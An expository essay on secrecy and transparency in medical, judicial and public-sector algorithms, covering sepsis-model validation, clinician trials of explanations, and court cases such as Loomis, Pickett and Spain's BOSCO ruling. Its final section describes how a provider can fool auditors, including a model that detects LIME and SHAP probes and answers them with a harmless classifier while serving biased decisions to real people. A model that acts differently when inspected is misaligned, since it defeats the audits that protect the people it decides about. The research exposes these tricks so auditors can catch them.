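Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test.

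Hospitals knew that Epic had fitted its model, a fairly simple penalized logistic regression, to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. It had not published the formula or the evidence, so independent researchers could not examine either. Epic later told the trade press that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and inputs. If so, Epic hid the model from the public more than from its customers, whose access did not lead to a prompt public test.

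In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model without needing its weights. The University of Michigan's hospital was already running the model and storing its scores, so they compared the scores with what happened to the patients. They covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

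The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Doctors had often noticed the sepsis already. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of all those who had it, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

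Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined and timed. The Michigan team used a standard clinical definition and counted only scores from before sepsis began. Epic had timed sepsis from when doctors started treating it, and one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A model can look accurate on such a test because its inputs reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model's ability to rank patients fell to about the level of chance when they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the condition.

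The Michigan results come from one hospital system, and a poor score doesn't prove that alerts are useless. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomized 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital into two groups and showed doctors and pharmacists the model's alerts for only one group. Patients in that group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other.

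In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's use of doctors' orders as inputs, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results led to changes in a proprietary model, although the researchers never published its weights.

If the formula had been disclosed, an outsider who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs could have guessed the flaw before anyone ran a study. A list of inputs would have been enough for that, and the FDA now recommends that software exempt from regulation as a device provide one. Sepsis alerts don't qualify for the exemption, because the FDA's nonbinding guidance classes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device.

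### What European device rules add

The eye-screening model would also be a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and is in a higher class if mistakes could cause serious harm. A *notified body*, usually a private company designated by a government, has to assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

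The notified body receives technical documentation on the software's design, risk management, validation and clinical evidence. The regulation also requires developers to take information security into account and to state the IT security measures needed to run the software. It does not mention adversarial examples. The AI Act's explicit requirement to resist them will start to apply to medical devices in 2028.

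The hospital gets instructions that state the device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. Only makers of implants and of devices in the highest class must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. The eye-screening model would probably be in class IIa or IIb, so a patient or outside researcher would have no right under this regulation to see the evidence that convinced the notified body.

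Some companies publish that evidence voluntarily. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 products on sale in Europe and found none for 64. Publishing a validation study would reveal nothing about a model's weights, so security does not explain the missing evidence.

### How far the information travels

For the eye-screening model, the main documents reach people roughly as follows:

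| Person or body | What they receive | What usually stops before them |
|---|---|---|
| FDA or notified body | Technical description, validation data, security documents | Any details the rules do not ask for |
| Clinic or hospital | Instructions, performance figures, known risks | Description of the algorithm, full validation data |
| Clinician | The result, perhaps a heat map, and the label if the clinic passes it on | Local error rates, unless the clinic measures them |
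| Patient | The result and advice on what to do next | Nearly everything else |

Security accounts for only the first part of this loss. Many clinics never calculate the error rate among their own patients, so their clinicians don't see it. That rate can differ a lot from the figure on the label. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Aaron Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested products from five companies on 311,604 photographs of American veterans. The products caught between 51% and 86% of the patients who needed a referral.

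The researchers did not name the companies in the results. A clinic can learn from the article that some retinal models miss half of the cases, but it cannot tell whether it has bought one of them. Anonymity probably made it easier to recruit companies, though most of those invited still declined. It protected the companies' reputations and had nothing to do with adversarial attacks.

Patients have few rights to information specifically about medical AI. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, but not to explain how the AI reached a result. A patient who knows that a model analyzed their photograph can at least ask for a person to look at it too.

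### Do explanations help clinicians?

An explanation could help a clinician decide when to trust the model and when to overrule it. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this on retinal photographs in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs with no help, with the model's grade, or with its grade and a heat map. Without help, they detected 79.4% of the cases that needed attention. The grade alone raised this to 87.5%, and adding the heat map raised it to 88.7%.

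Most of the benefit therefore came from the answer. The heat map also made the ophthalmologists less accurate on patients without the disease, perhaps because highlighting makes any spot look suspicious.

The model in that experiment was good. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens with a bad one. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states each received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with a prediction from an ordinary model, and others with a prediction from a model deliberately biased to, for example, diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

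| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the lungs or heart, which should have warned the clinicians. The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in this way, so training might help. The clinicians were also reading short cases online, with no patients at risk.

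Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is much better evidence for that concern. It also casts doubt on the remedy, since these clinicians had time to review the basis for the advice and still followed it.

Later trials mostly suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 skin images. Their system named the features dermatologists look for and marked where it had found them. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their rates of correct diagnosis for melanomas and for harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a system that gave only its answer.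 An earlier and larger study by the same group had found that such explanations increased confidence but not accuracy, so the benefit is probably small.

Explanations can also persuade people without making them more accurate. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, asked 63 doctors how much blood a patient would need for surgery, showed them a model's advice and let them revise their answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), doctors who saw only the advice scored 0.50. A chart of feature scores raised this to 0.61, and a chart with a written clinical explanation raised it to 0.73. Greater acceptance helps if the model is right, but the study measured acceptance, so it cannot show whether a persuasive explanation would also have made doctors accept bad advice.

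Training in the use of AI does not prevent this problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI worked through cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

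### Is validation enough?

Alex John London (2019), a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have never had to understand how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and lithium's is still uncertain, but they had evidence that both drugs worked. Some treatments with a convincing rationale turned out to be harmful. On this view, a regulator should ask for proof that a model is accurate for a specific use and not sacrifice accuracy for an explanation.

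Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, but for a more technical reason. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights part of a lung, the clinician has to guess whether the output depended on a sign of pneumonia or on some irrelevant detail, and people tend to assume it was the sign of pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues consider explanations useful for developers looking for faults in a model, but think thorough validation protects patients better.

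One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on local cameras, patients and record-keeping. Epic's model had passed its developer's validation. London's argument therefore supports testing models repeatedly where people use them, which requires much more than one trial before sale.

Validation also measures average performance, but a patient may reasonably want to know about their own case. If a model is right 90% of the time, the clinician still has to decide whether this case is among the other 10%. A heat map centered on a smudge gives the clinician a reason to retake the photograph, which a table of error rates cannot do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) add that doctors should help patients weigh a recommendation against their own values.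 A doctor who can say only that the computer recommends surgery cannot do this well.

Their objection is strongest for treatment. Patients differ in how they weigh a longer life against side effects, so they need to know what a recommendation assumes. With the eye-screening model, almost everyone wants to know the same thing, whether the retina is damaged. A specialist who examines the patient after a referral can also give reasons that do not depend on the model. A patient who is wrongly given the all-clear is worse off, because nobody will examine the eye again until the next screening.

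*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) proposes a standard that avoids some of this dispute. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis, and so need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the clinicians divided the work. Two of the four are largely questions of validation, and none requires disclosing the model's internals.

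The experiments support both London and Ghassemi and colleagues on safety. Explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following a bad model, whereas outside validation exposed a bad model that was widely used. That is a reason to put testing first, but a patient may still be entitled to an explanation even if it does not make the average diagnosis more accurate.

### What these duties would give an attacker

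Comparing the disclosure duties with the list of details that Bortsova and colleagues advised medical developers to withhold shows where security and transparency actually conflict:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Architecture or starting weights | Sources of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for retinal software | FDA | Algorithm description, in confidence | In confidence, if the FDA asks |
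| FDA test for exempt software | Clinicians | General approach only | Description of the data, such as collection sites |
| ONC source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Users of certified record software | Not required | Description of the data |
| European device rules | Notified body | Design documents, in confidence | In confidence |

None of these duties requires a company to give its weights to clinicians or patients. The duties conflict with Bortsova and colleagues' advice mainly over the training data. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, but an attacker could use the same description of the data to look for similar images and train a better surrogate model.

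For the pre-trained retinal classifier, this would add little risk, because attacks worked well even when the surrogate and the target were trained on different images. It would add more risk for a model trained from scratch, like the tissue classifier. A developer could still describe the patients' ages and ethnic groups and the types of camera used without naming a downloadable dataset. That would give the clinic most of the information it needs and be less useful to an attacker.

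The list of software components might reveal slightly more, for instance if it named a public pre-trained network. The FDA can keep its copy confidential, but a hospital's security staff also need the list to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

Developers often reveal much more in scientific journals than any of these rules require. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) reported that Google's retinal model used the Inception-v3 architecture and that they had started from ImageNet weights. An attacker choosing a surrogate would want these two facts most, and a clinician can judge the model well without either.

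## Courts and public authorities: secret systems and the right to contest them

A patient who doubts the eye-screening model can ask a specialist to examine the retina. But people challenging a risk score in court or a computer's refusal of a benefit usually have to persuade a court or an agency that the system was wrong, often without knowing how it works. In most cases that have reached judges, a company had withheld its system as a trade secret. The main exception is a Spanish case about electricity bills, in which the government argued that publishing a program would expose state computers to attack.

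### Checking the facts but not the formula

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and interview answers. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

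Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and the information behind them, but not how COMPAS weighed that information. He argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not challenge the scientific basis of the scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, that the sentencing judge had not seen the formula either, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from relying on a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required pre-sentence reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority defendants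 as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the facts is less useful than the court suggested. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found that one of the answers recorded about him was wrong, but without the weights he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. Someone with access to COMPAS could have found out by rerunning it with the correct answer.

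A defendant is also no better off when the judge knows as little about the formula as they do. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in Loomis's case, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the majority had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

### When the secret score decides the outcome

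Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept the equations and source code secret, even from the district, so neither the district nor its teachers could check a score.

The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected several of its claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The judge noted that errors ranging from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores, because the model calculated them together. Each score depended partly on the records of pupils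 in other teachers' classes, so a list of factors would have been of little use to a teacher.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body bases such important decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case was settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

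Houston and Wisconsin relied on similarly secret scoring systems, and the cases seem to have come out differently mostly because the scores carried different weight. The sentencing judge could point to Loomis's record and conduct, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of the score. This distinction is hard to apply because a judge who has seen a "high risk" label may not know how much it influenced the sentence.

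### Reading the code under a protective order

In New Jersey, prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. The items carried DNA from several people. TrueAllele calculates how much more likely such a mixture is if a particular person contributed to it than if they did not. Its maker, Cybergenetics, called the source code a trade secret and offered to let a defence expert inspect it only on strict terms, including a $1 million liability if any secrets leaked. Pickett's lawyers considered the terms unworkable, and the trial judge refused to order access on better ones.

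In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court reversed that decision. It ordered prosecutors to give the defence the code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The defence could then use its findings at a hearing on whether the software was reliable enough to be admitted as evidence. Cybergenetics had pointed to published validation studies, but its own staff had written many of them, and the court did not think the studies could replace independent review. The ruling binds New Jersey's trial courts, although a defendant still has to give a good reason for needing the code.

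The program has about 170,000 lines of code, and the company said that reading all of it would take a person eight and a half years. An expert can search for particular problems much faster. When a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to disclose the code of a similar program, a defence expert found that it dropped some DNA data from its calculations under certain conditions. The laboratory had not disclosed this, and a study of the program's average accuracy would not necessarily have revealed it.

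### Rules for evidence from machines

These rulings apply only in certain jurisdictions, so defendants elsewhere depend on general rules of evidence. In August 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts published draft Rule 707 for public comment. Under the draft, a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. In its notes, the committee suggests asking whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The rule would not cover simple scientific instruments. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

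The draft would give someone like Pickett limited help, because it creates no right to see code or weights. It would not help someone like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Idaho has a more direct rule for tools used in bail decisions. A 2019 law opens the records used to build or validate them to public inspection and bars companies from citing trade secrets to resist disclosure in a criminal case.

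English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption contributed to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted more than 900 postmasters, largely on figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. CEPA's *Bugs Beware UK Post Office Scandal Demands Software Companies Come Clean* recounts that one bug caused errors in the end-of-day totals that the postmasters could not detect. An independent report exposed failures in the software, but nobody acted on it. In January 2025, the British government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

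Horizon used no machine learning, but the postmasters were in much the same position as a defendant given a secret risk score. The information they needed to cast doubt on the system belonged to the organisations that relied on it.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO uses government records to check whether applicants meet the legal conditions, then returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. Applicants who get a red flag are not told why.

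Civio, a Spanish non-profit that scrutinises public bodies, had built an online tool that people could use to check whether they qualified. According to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions*, some users reported that electricity companies had turned them down even though they were eligible according to the tool. In September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. Spain's Transparency Council, which handles such complaints, ordered it to release everything except the code, which the Council considered intellectual property.

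The documents were enough for Civio to find two errors. Large families qualify whatever their income, but BOSCO tried to look up their tax records and returned "calculation can't be performed" if they had not consented. People with a widow's or widower's pension were refused if they applied as pensioners, even if they qualified on the basis of low income. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) put the number of recipients at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, and attributed the gap to the complicated procedure and the lack of information as well as the software.

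Civio went to court for the code because it wanted to know whether there were more errors.

### What the lower courts accepted

The government relied on two expert reports. One came from the National Cryptologic Centre, the state's cybersecurity authority, and concluded that revealing source code "objectively" makes the weaknesses of any computer application more severe. The other came from the head of information technology at the ministry of industry, whose department ran BOSCO.

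The official warned in the report that an attacker could study the code and find a *zero-day vulnerability*, a flaw unknown to the defenders. The ministry would have trouble detecting an attack through such a flaw, and would have no patches or antivirus tools to stop it. The attacker could then read or change applicants' data, including their income, their disabilities and whether they were victims of gender-based violence or terrorism. The official added that the attacker might get into other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or use the ministry's name for blackmail and phishing.

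A first-instance court accepted these arguments in December 2021, and the National High Court upheld its decision in April 2024. The courts also held that secrecy did not harm applicants' rights, reasoning that BOSCO was only a tool and that anyone refused the discount could still show that they met the legal conditions.

Civio replied that only electricity companies could access BOSCO, from controlled environments, and that competent programmers keep passwords in separate files, not in the code. It wanted only the part of the code that decides who qualifies, so the ministry could have left out the part that connects to other databases. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* also notes that the government published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, while fighting to keep BOSCO's secret.

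The official's warning is plausible, because an attacker who can read a program can find its flaws more easily. But the report listed what an attacker might do after breaking in, and neither court asked how much disclosing the code would raise the chance of a break-in. Some of the report's reasoning was also weak, since patches from the operating system's makers would not fix a flaw in BOSCO's own code, whether or not that code was public.

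### Why the Supreme Court reversed them

Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*. The court could not reopen questions of fact, so it accepted the finding that disclosure carries a security risk and asked whether that risk justified the refusal.

Civio had argued that the government should not have been allowed to rely on security at all. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) complained that the government had raised security only once the case was in court. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, partly because the ministry had already cited national and public security to the Transparency Council, which had dismissed the claim as unsupported. In any case, Spanish procedure lets both sides bring new arguments to court.

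The government lost on the substance. Spain's transparency law allows officials to refuse information that would harm public security, but the refusal must be justified and proportionate, and officials must weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. The lower courts had not done this weighing. The Cryptologic Centre's report also weakened the government's case, because its objection that disclosure makes the weaknesses of *any* application worse would apply to every request for source code. Accepting that objection would give the state an absolute veto that the legislature had not created.

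The judges also doubted that secrecy was the only way to keep the system safe. Officials can usually foresee the risks of disclosure and design the software to withstand them. Publication gives them a reason to do so, and independent readers may find flaws early enough to fix them. The court presented this benefit as no more certain than the risk, but outside readers have found flaws in practice. When the Australian Capital Territory published its voting software in March 2024, outside experts quickly saw that the method for shuffling stored votes was insecure. Officials had promised shuffling for the 2020 election, but outsiders could not check it because the code was secret then.

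The Tribunal Supremo weighed the case for secrecy against the interests of the people who depend on the discount. They received no reasons for BOSCO's decisions, one error could affect thousands of applicants, and no independent authority was checking the program. Civio already had documents describing how BOSCO was supposed to work, but only the code could show exactly whether the program followed the law.

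The intellectual property claim also failed. Copyright protects the code, but the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not trying to sell it. The court suggested that the government could reduce any remaining risk by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes. Such terms would resemble the protective order in *Pickett*, but they would prevent much of the outside scrutiny that the court believed can make software safer.

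### What harm does a government have to show?

The Tribunal Supremo found that the government had not described the security risks in enough detail, and that the risks were in any case confined to a narrow operation that the government itself had called merely auxiliary. The court did not say what would have been enough, but its reasoning suggests that a general claim that access to code helps attackers would not be. A government would probably have to identify a danger specific to the system, explain why better design or partial disclosure could not deal with it, and show that the danger outweighs the public's interest in checking the decisions.

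The personal data in the connected databases did not change the outcome, because Civio had asked for the program, which contains no applicant's records. A learned model is harder to separate from its training data, so a hospital that refused to publish a model's weights to protect patients' privacy would have a more specific argument than the ministry had.

The court's point about fixing flaws is also less convincing for learned models. If an outsider finds a bug in BOSCO, a programmer can correct the faulty lines, but a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples doesn't come from particular lines of code.

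### Has Spain released the code?

According to Civio, the ministry had not handed over BOSCO's code by the end of 2025. Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a new €25,000 project in August to record which other Spanish agencies are ignoring the precedent and what excuses they give. Civio's targets include algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Vink does not mention whether the ministry has delivered the code.

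Other Spanish authorities had moved in Civio's favour before the ruling. The Transparency Council stopped opposing the request. The data protection agency decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions under the GDPR and penalised the ministry, according to Wisner Glusko (2025) in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*. The agency's decision undercuts the lower courts' view of BOSCO as a mere tool. Wisner Glusko also says legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling matters, with one calling it a milestone and another much ado about nothing.

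The judgment has no direct force outside Spain. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an analysis by the Free Software Foundation Europe, notes that French law treats source code as a public document in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer asked for the source code of an app that streams parliamentary debates and lost in court.

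### What would each kind of disclosure let someone do?

BOSCO applies rules that the legislature and the government wrote, so a reader who knows the law and can read code can compare the program with those rules. Any difference is a mistake. Many risk scores have no such standard because developers fit them to past cases. No statute sets how much a conviction at 19 should count, and a program can apply the formula perfectly and still predict badly.

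| What the person gets | Written rules, as in BOSCO | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | Little that the law does not already state | Object to a factor, or ask what is recorded under it |
| The facts recorded about them | Correct a mistake and show that the result should change | Correct a mistake, without knowing if it mattered |
| Weights | Usually none exist | Recalculate a simple score; with the architecture, have an expert test a complex one |
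| Source code | Compare the program with the law | Check that the program works as described |
| Error rates by group | Show that wrong refusals are common | Argue that the score is unreliable for people like them |

Suppose a risk score adds two points for each conviction and counts anyone with ten or more points as high risk. A defendant with 11 points discovers that one of the convictions belongs to somebody else. With only the list of factors, they can correct the record, but they need the weight and the threshold to show that the correct score is 9, which is not high risk.

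An expert with the weights and architecture of a large neural network could run the model on altered versions of the defendant's record, but supervised access to the running system would allow the same test. Source code alone may be even less useful, because it can be short and generic, while almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights.

None of this shows a defendant whether the score is accurate. Accuracy was the issue in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), in which a Métis prisoner challenged the psychological and risk tests that Canada's prison service used on him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken the law by relying on the tests without making sure they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not need secret code to win this argument. Spanish prisons have used a table of risk factors in decisions about temporary leave since 1993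 without updating it. Civio built a public simulator of the table in 2025 and studied 250 court decisions. The simulator shows how each factor changes the result, but checking whether the table still predicts anything requires outcome data.

### Which reasons for secrecy have courts accepted?

Courts have generally accepted that companies have trade secrets worth protecting, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences of secrecy. In Wisconsin, the defendant had to manage without the formula, while in Houston the school district had to stop using the scores for dismissals. The New Jersey court compromised by letting the defence see the secret while keeping it from competitors. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the maker of a facial recognition system would not reveal details of its training data. The English Court of Appeal thought this commercially understandable,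 but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty to check the system for bias. Like the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on credit scores, the ruling shows that a company's secrecy may be legitimate without being decisive.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It withheld the risk model and its indicators because people might game the system by changing their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The court did not order the government to publish the model, so its decision does not exclude a system with some secret indicators and better independent checks. In the BOSCO case, the Spanish government also cited the protection of its inspection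 work, a ground that would cover gaming, but it gave no reasons, and the Tribunal Supremo dismissed the claim.

Courts have examined security less than any other reason for secrecy. Two Spanish courts accepted it in general terms, but the country's highest court overruled them. The Wisconsin, Houston and New Jersey cases centered on trade secrets. None of these courts considered whether releasing a model's weights would make adversarial examples or transfer attacks easier.

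A provider that raised this argument could measure how often attacks on its model succeed with and without access to the weights, and so offer the kind of specific evidence the Spanish ministry lacked. Such evidence would probably help the maker of a retinal model with a defence like PubDef much more than the maker of a risk score based mostly on court records.

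## Explaining and checking a decision while the model stays hidden

An institution that keeps its model secret usually also writes the explanations of its decisions. A rejected loan applicant cannot see whether the bank's stated reasons come from the model that made the decision, and the bank may have a motive to give different ones. Researchers have shown several ways a provider could mislead people in this position. Remedies range from replacing the secret model with a simple public one to proving mathematically that an explanation came from the hidden model.

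### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that an online service can hide a discriminatory decision behind a false explanation, and that nobody can detect this from a single explanation. In the same way, a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will probably blame their shoes.

Suppose a lender secretly refuses everyone over 60. When a 62-year-old who earns £28,000 applies, the lender's software refuses her. It then looks for a rule that uses only permitted facts and would also refuse her, such as "refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000", and gives that rule as the reason. She can check that she earns less than £30,000 and that the lender refused her, so the explanation looks correct. If the next 62-year-old earns £50,000, the software finds a different rule for him.

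A suitable rule always exists. Each rule that would approve the applicant has an opposite that would refuse her, so exactly half of all possible rules match the lender's decision. Many of these would look absurd, but if the lender's model is a decision tree, the software can produce a natural-looking rule by taking the applicant's path through the tree and deleting the tests of prohibited facts.

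Somebody can expose the deception by finding an *incoherent pair*, two people who match on every permitted fact but get different decisions. If a 49-year-old who also earns £28,000 and matches the woman on every other permitted fact gets a loan, income was not the real reason for refusing her. A service produces at least one such pair if and only if it relies on prohibited facts.

To see how hard these pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four features as prohibited: employment, age, foreign nationality, and sex and marital status combined. They replaced a customer's values for these features with another customer's and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four features, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

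With all four replaced, the chance of finding nothing in n tries is 0.9575ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 107 pairs. With only sex and marital status replaced, it takes 1,704. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9%.)

The search takes this long partly because the prohibited facts rarely changed these networks' predictions. An investigator would need only a few well-chosen pairs to catch a lender that refused everyone over 60. But an ordinary applicant cannot run even a few tests, and the provider's security measures may obstruct people who try. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that rate limits would hinder the search. Detectors of query attacks would probably hinder it too, because they look for nearly identical inputs, and an incoherent pair is two such inputs. A provider that uses these controls would have to exempt legitimate investigators.

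### Fooling LIME and SHAP

An auditor could ignore the lender's explanations and run LIME or SHAP on the model directly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest provider can deceive these tools as well.

Both tools feed the model many altered versions of a person's record, and the altered records often look unlike those of real people. The provider can therefore train a detector to tell the two apart. It sends real records to a biased classifier and altered ones to a harmless classifier:

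e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier, ψ is the harmless one, and e is the combination the provider deploys. Real people get their decisions from f, but LIME and SHAP mostly receive answers from ψ, so their explanations describe ψ.

Slack and colleagues tried this with classifiers whose decisions depended entirely on one sensitive fact. An accurate explanation would have ranked that fact first every time.

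| Dataset | Sensitive fact | LIME explanations in which it lost first place | SHAP explanations in which it lost first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | White share of the population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 1,000 borrowers | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The version designed to fool LIME still made every biased decision on the test records. The version designed to fool SHAP matched the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of records, depending on the dataset. The method also needs a fairly accurate detector. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor can benefit from not announcing which tool they will use.

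None of this hides the outcomes. The COMPAS classifier still sorted real defendants by race, and anyone who compared its predictions for black and white defendants would have seen the difference.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A provider can also mislead people by choosing among explanations that are all defensible. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals each summarize a different aspect of how it behaves. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of 12 features, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth. For a model of German borrowers, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

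The provider also chooses the reference group with which SHAP compares a person. In a constructed example, Bordt and colleagues compared a person only with their own population group instead of with everyone, which moved almost the whole score from one feature to the other. A lender with a linear rule could exploit this by comparing each woman only with other women. Her value for sex would then equal the reference value, so SHAP would give sex a score of zero, however heavily the rule penalizes women.

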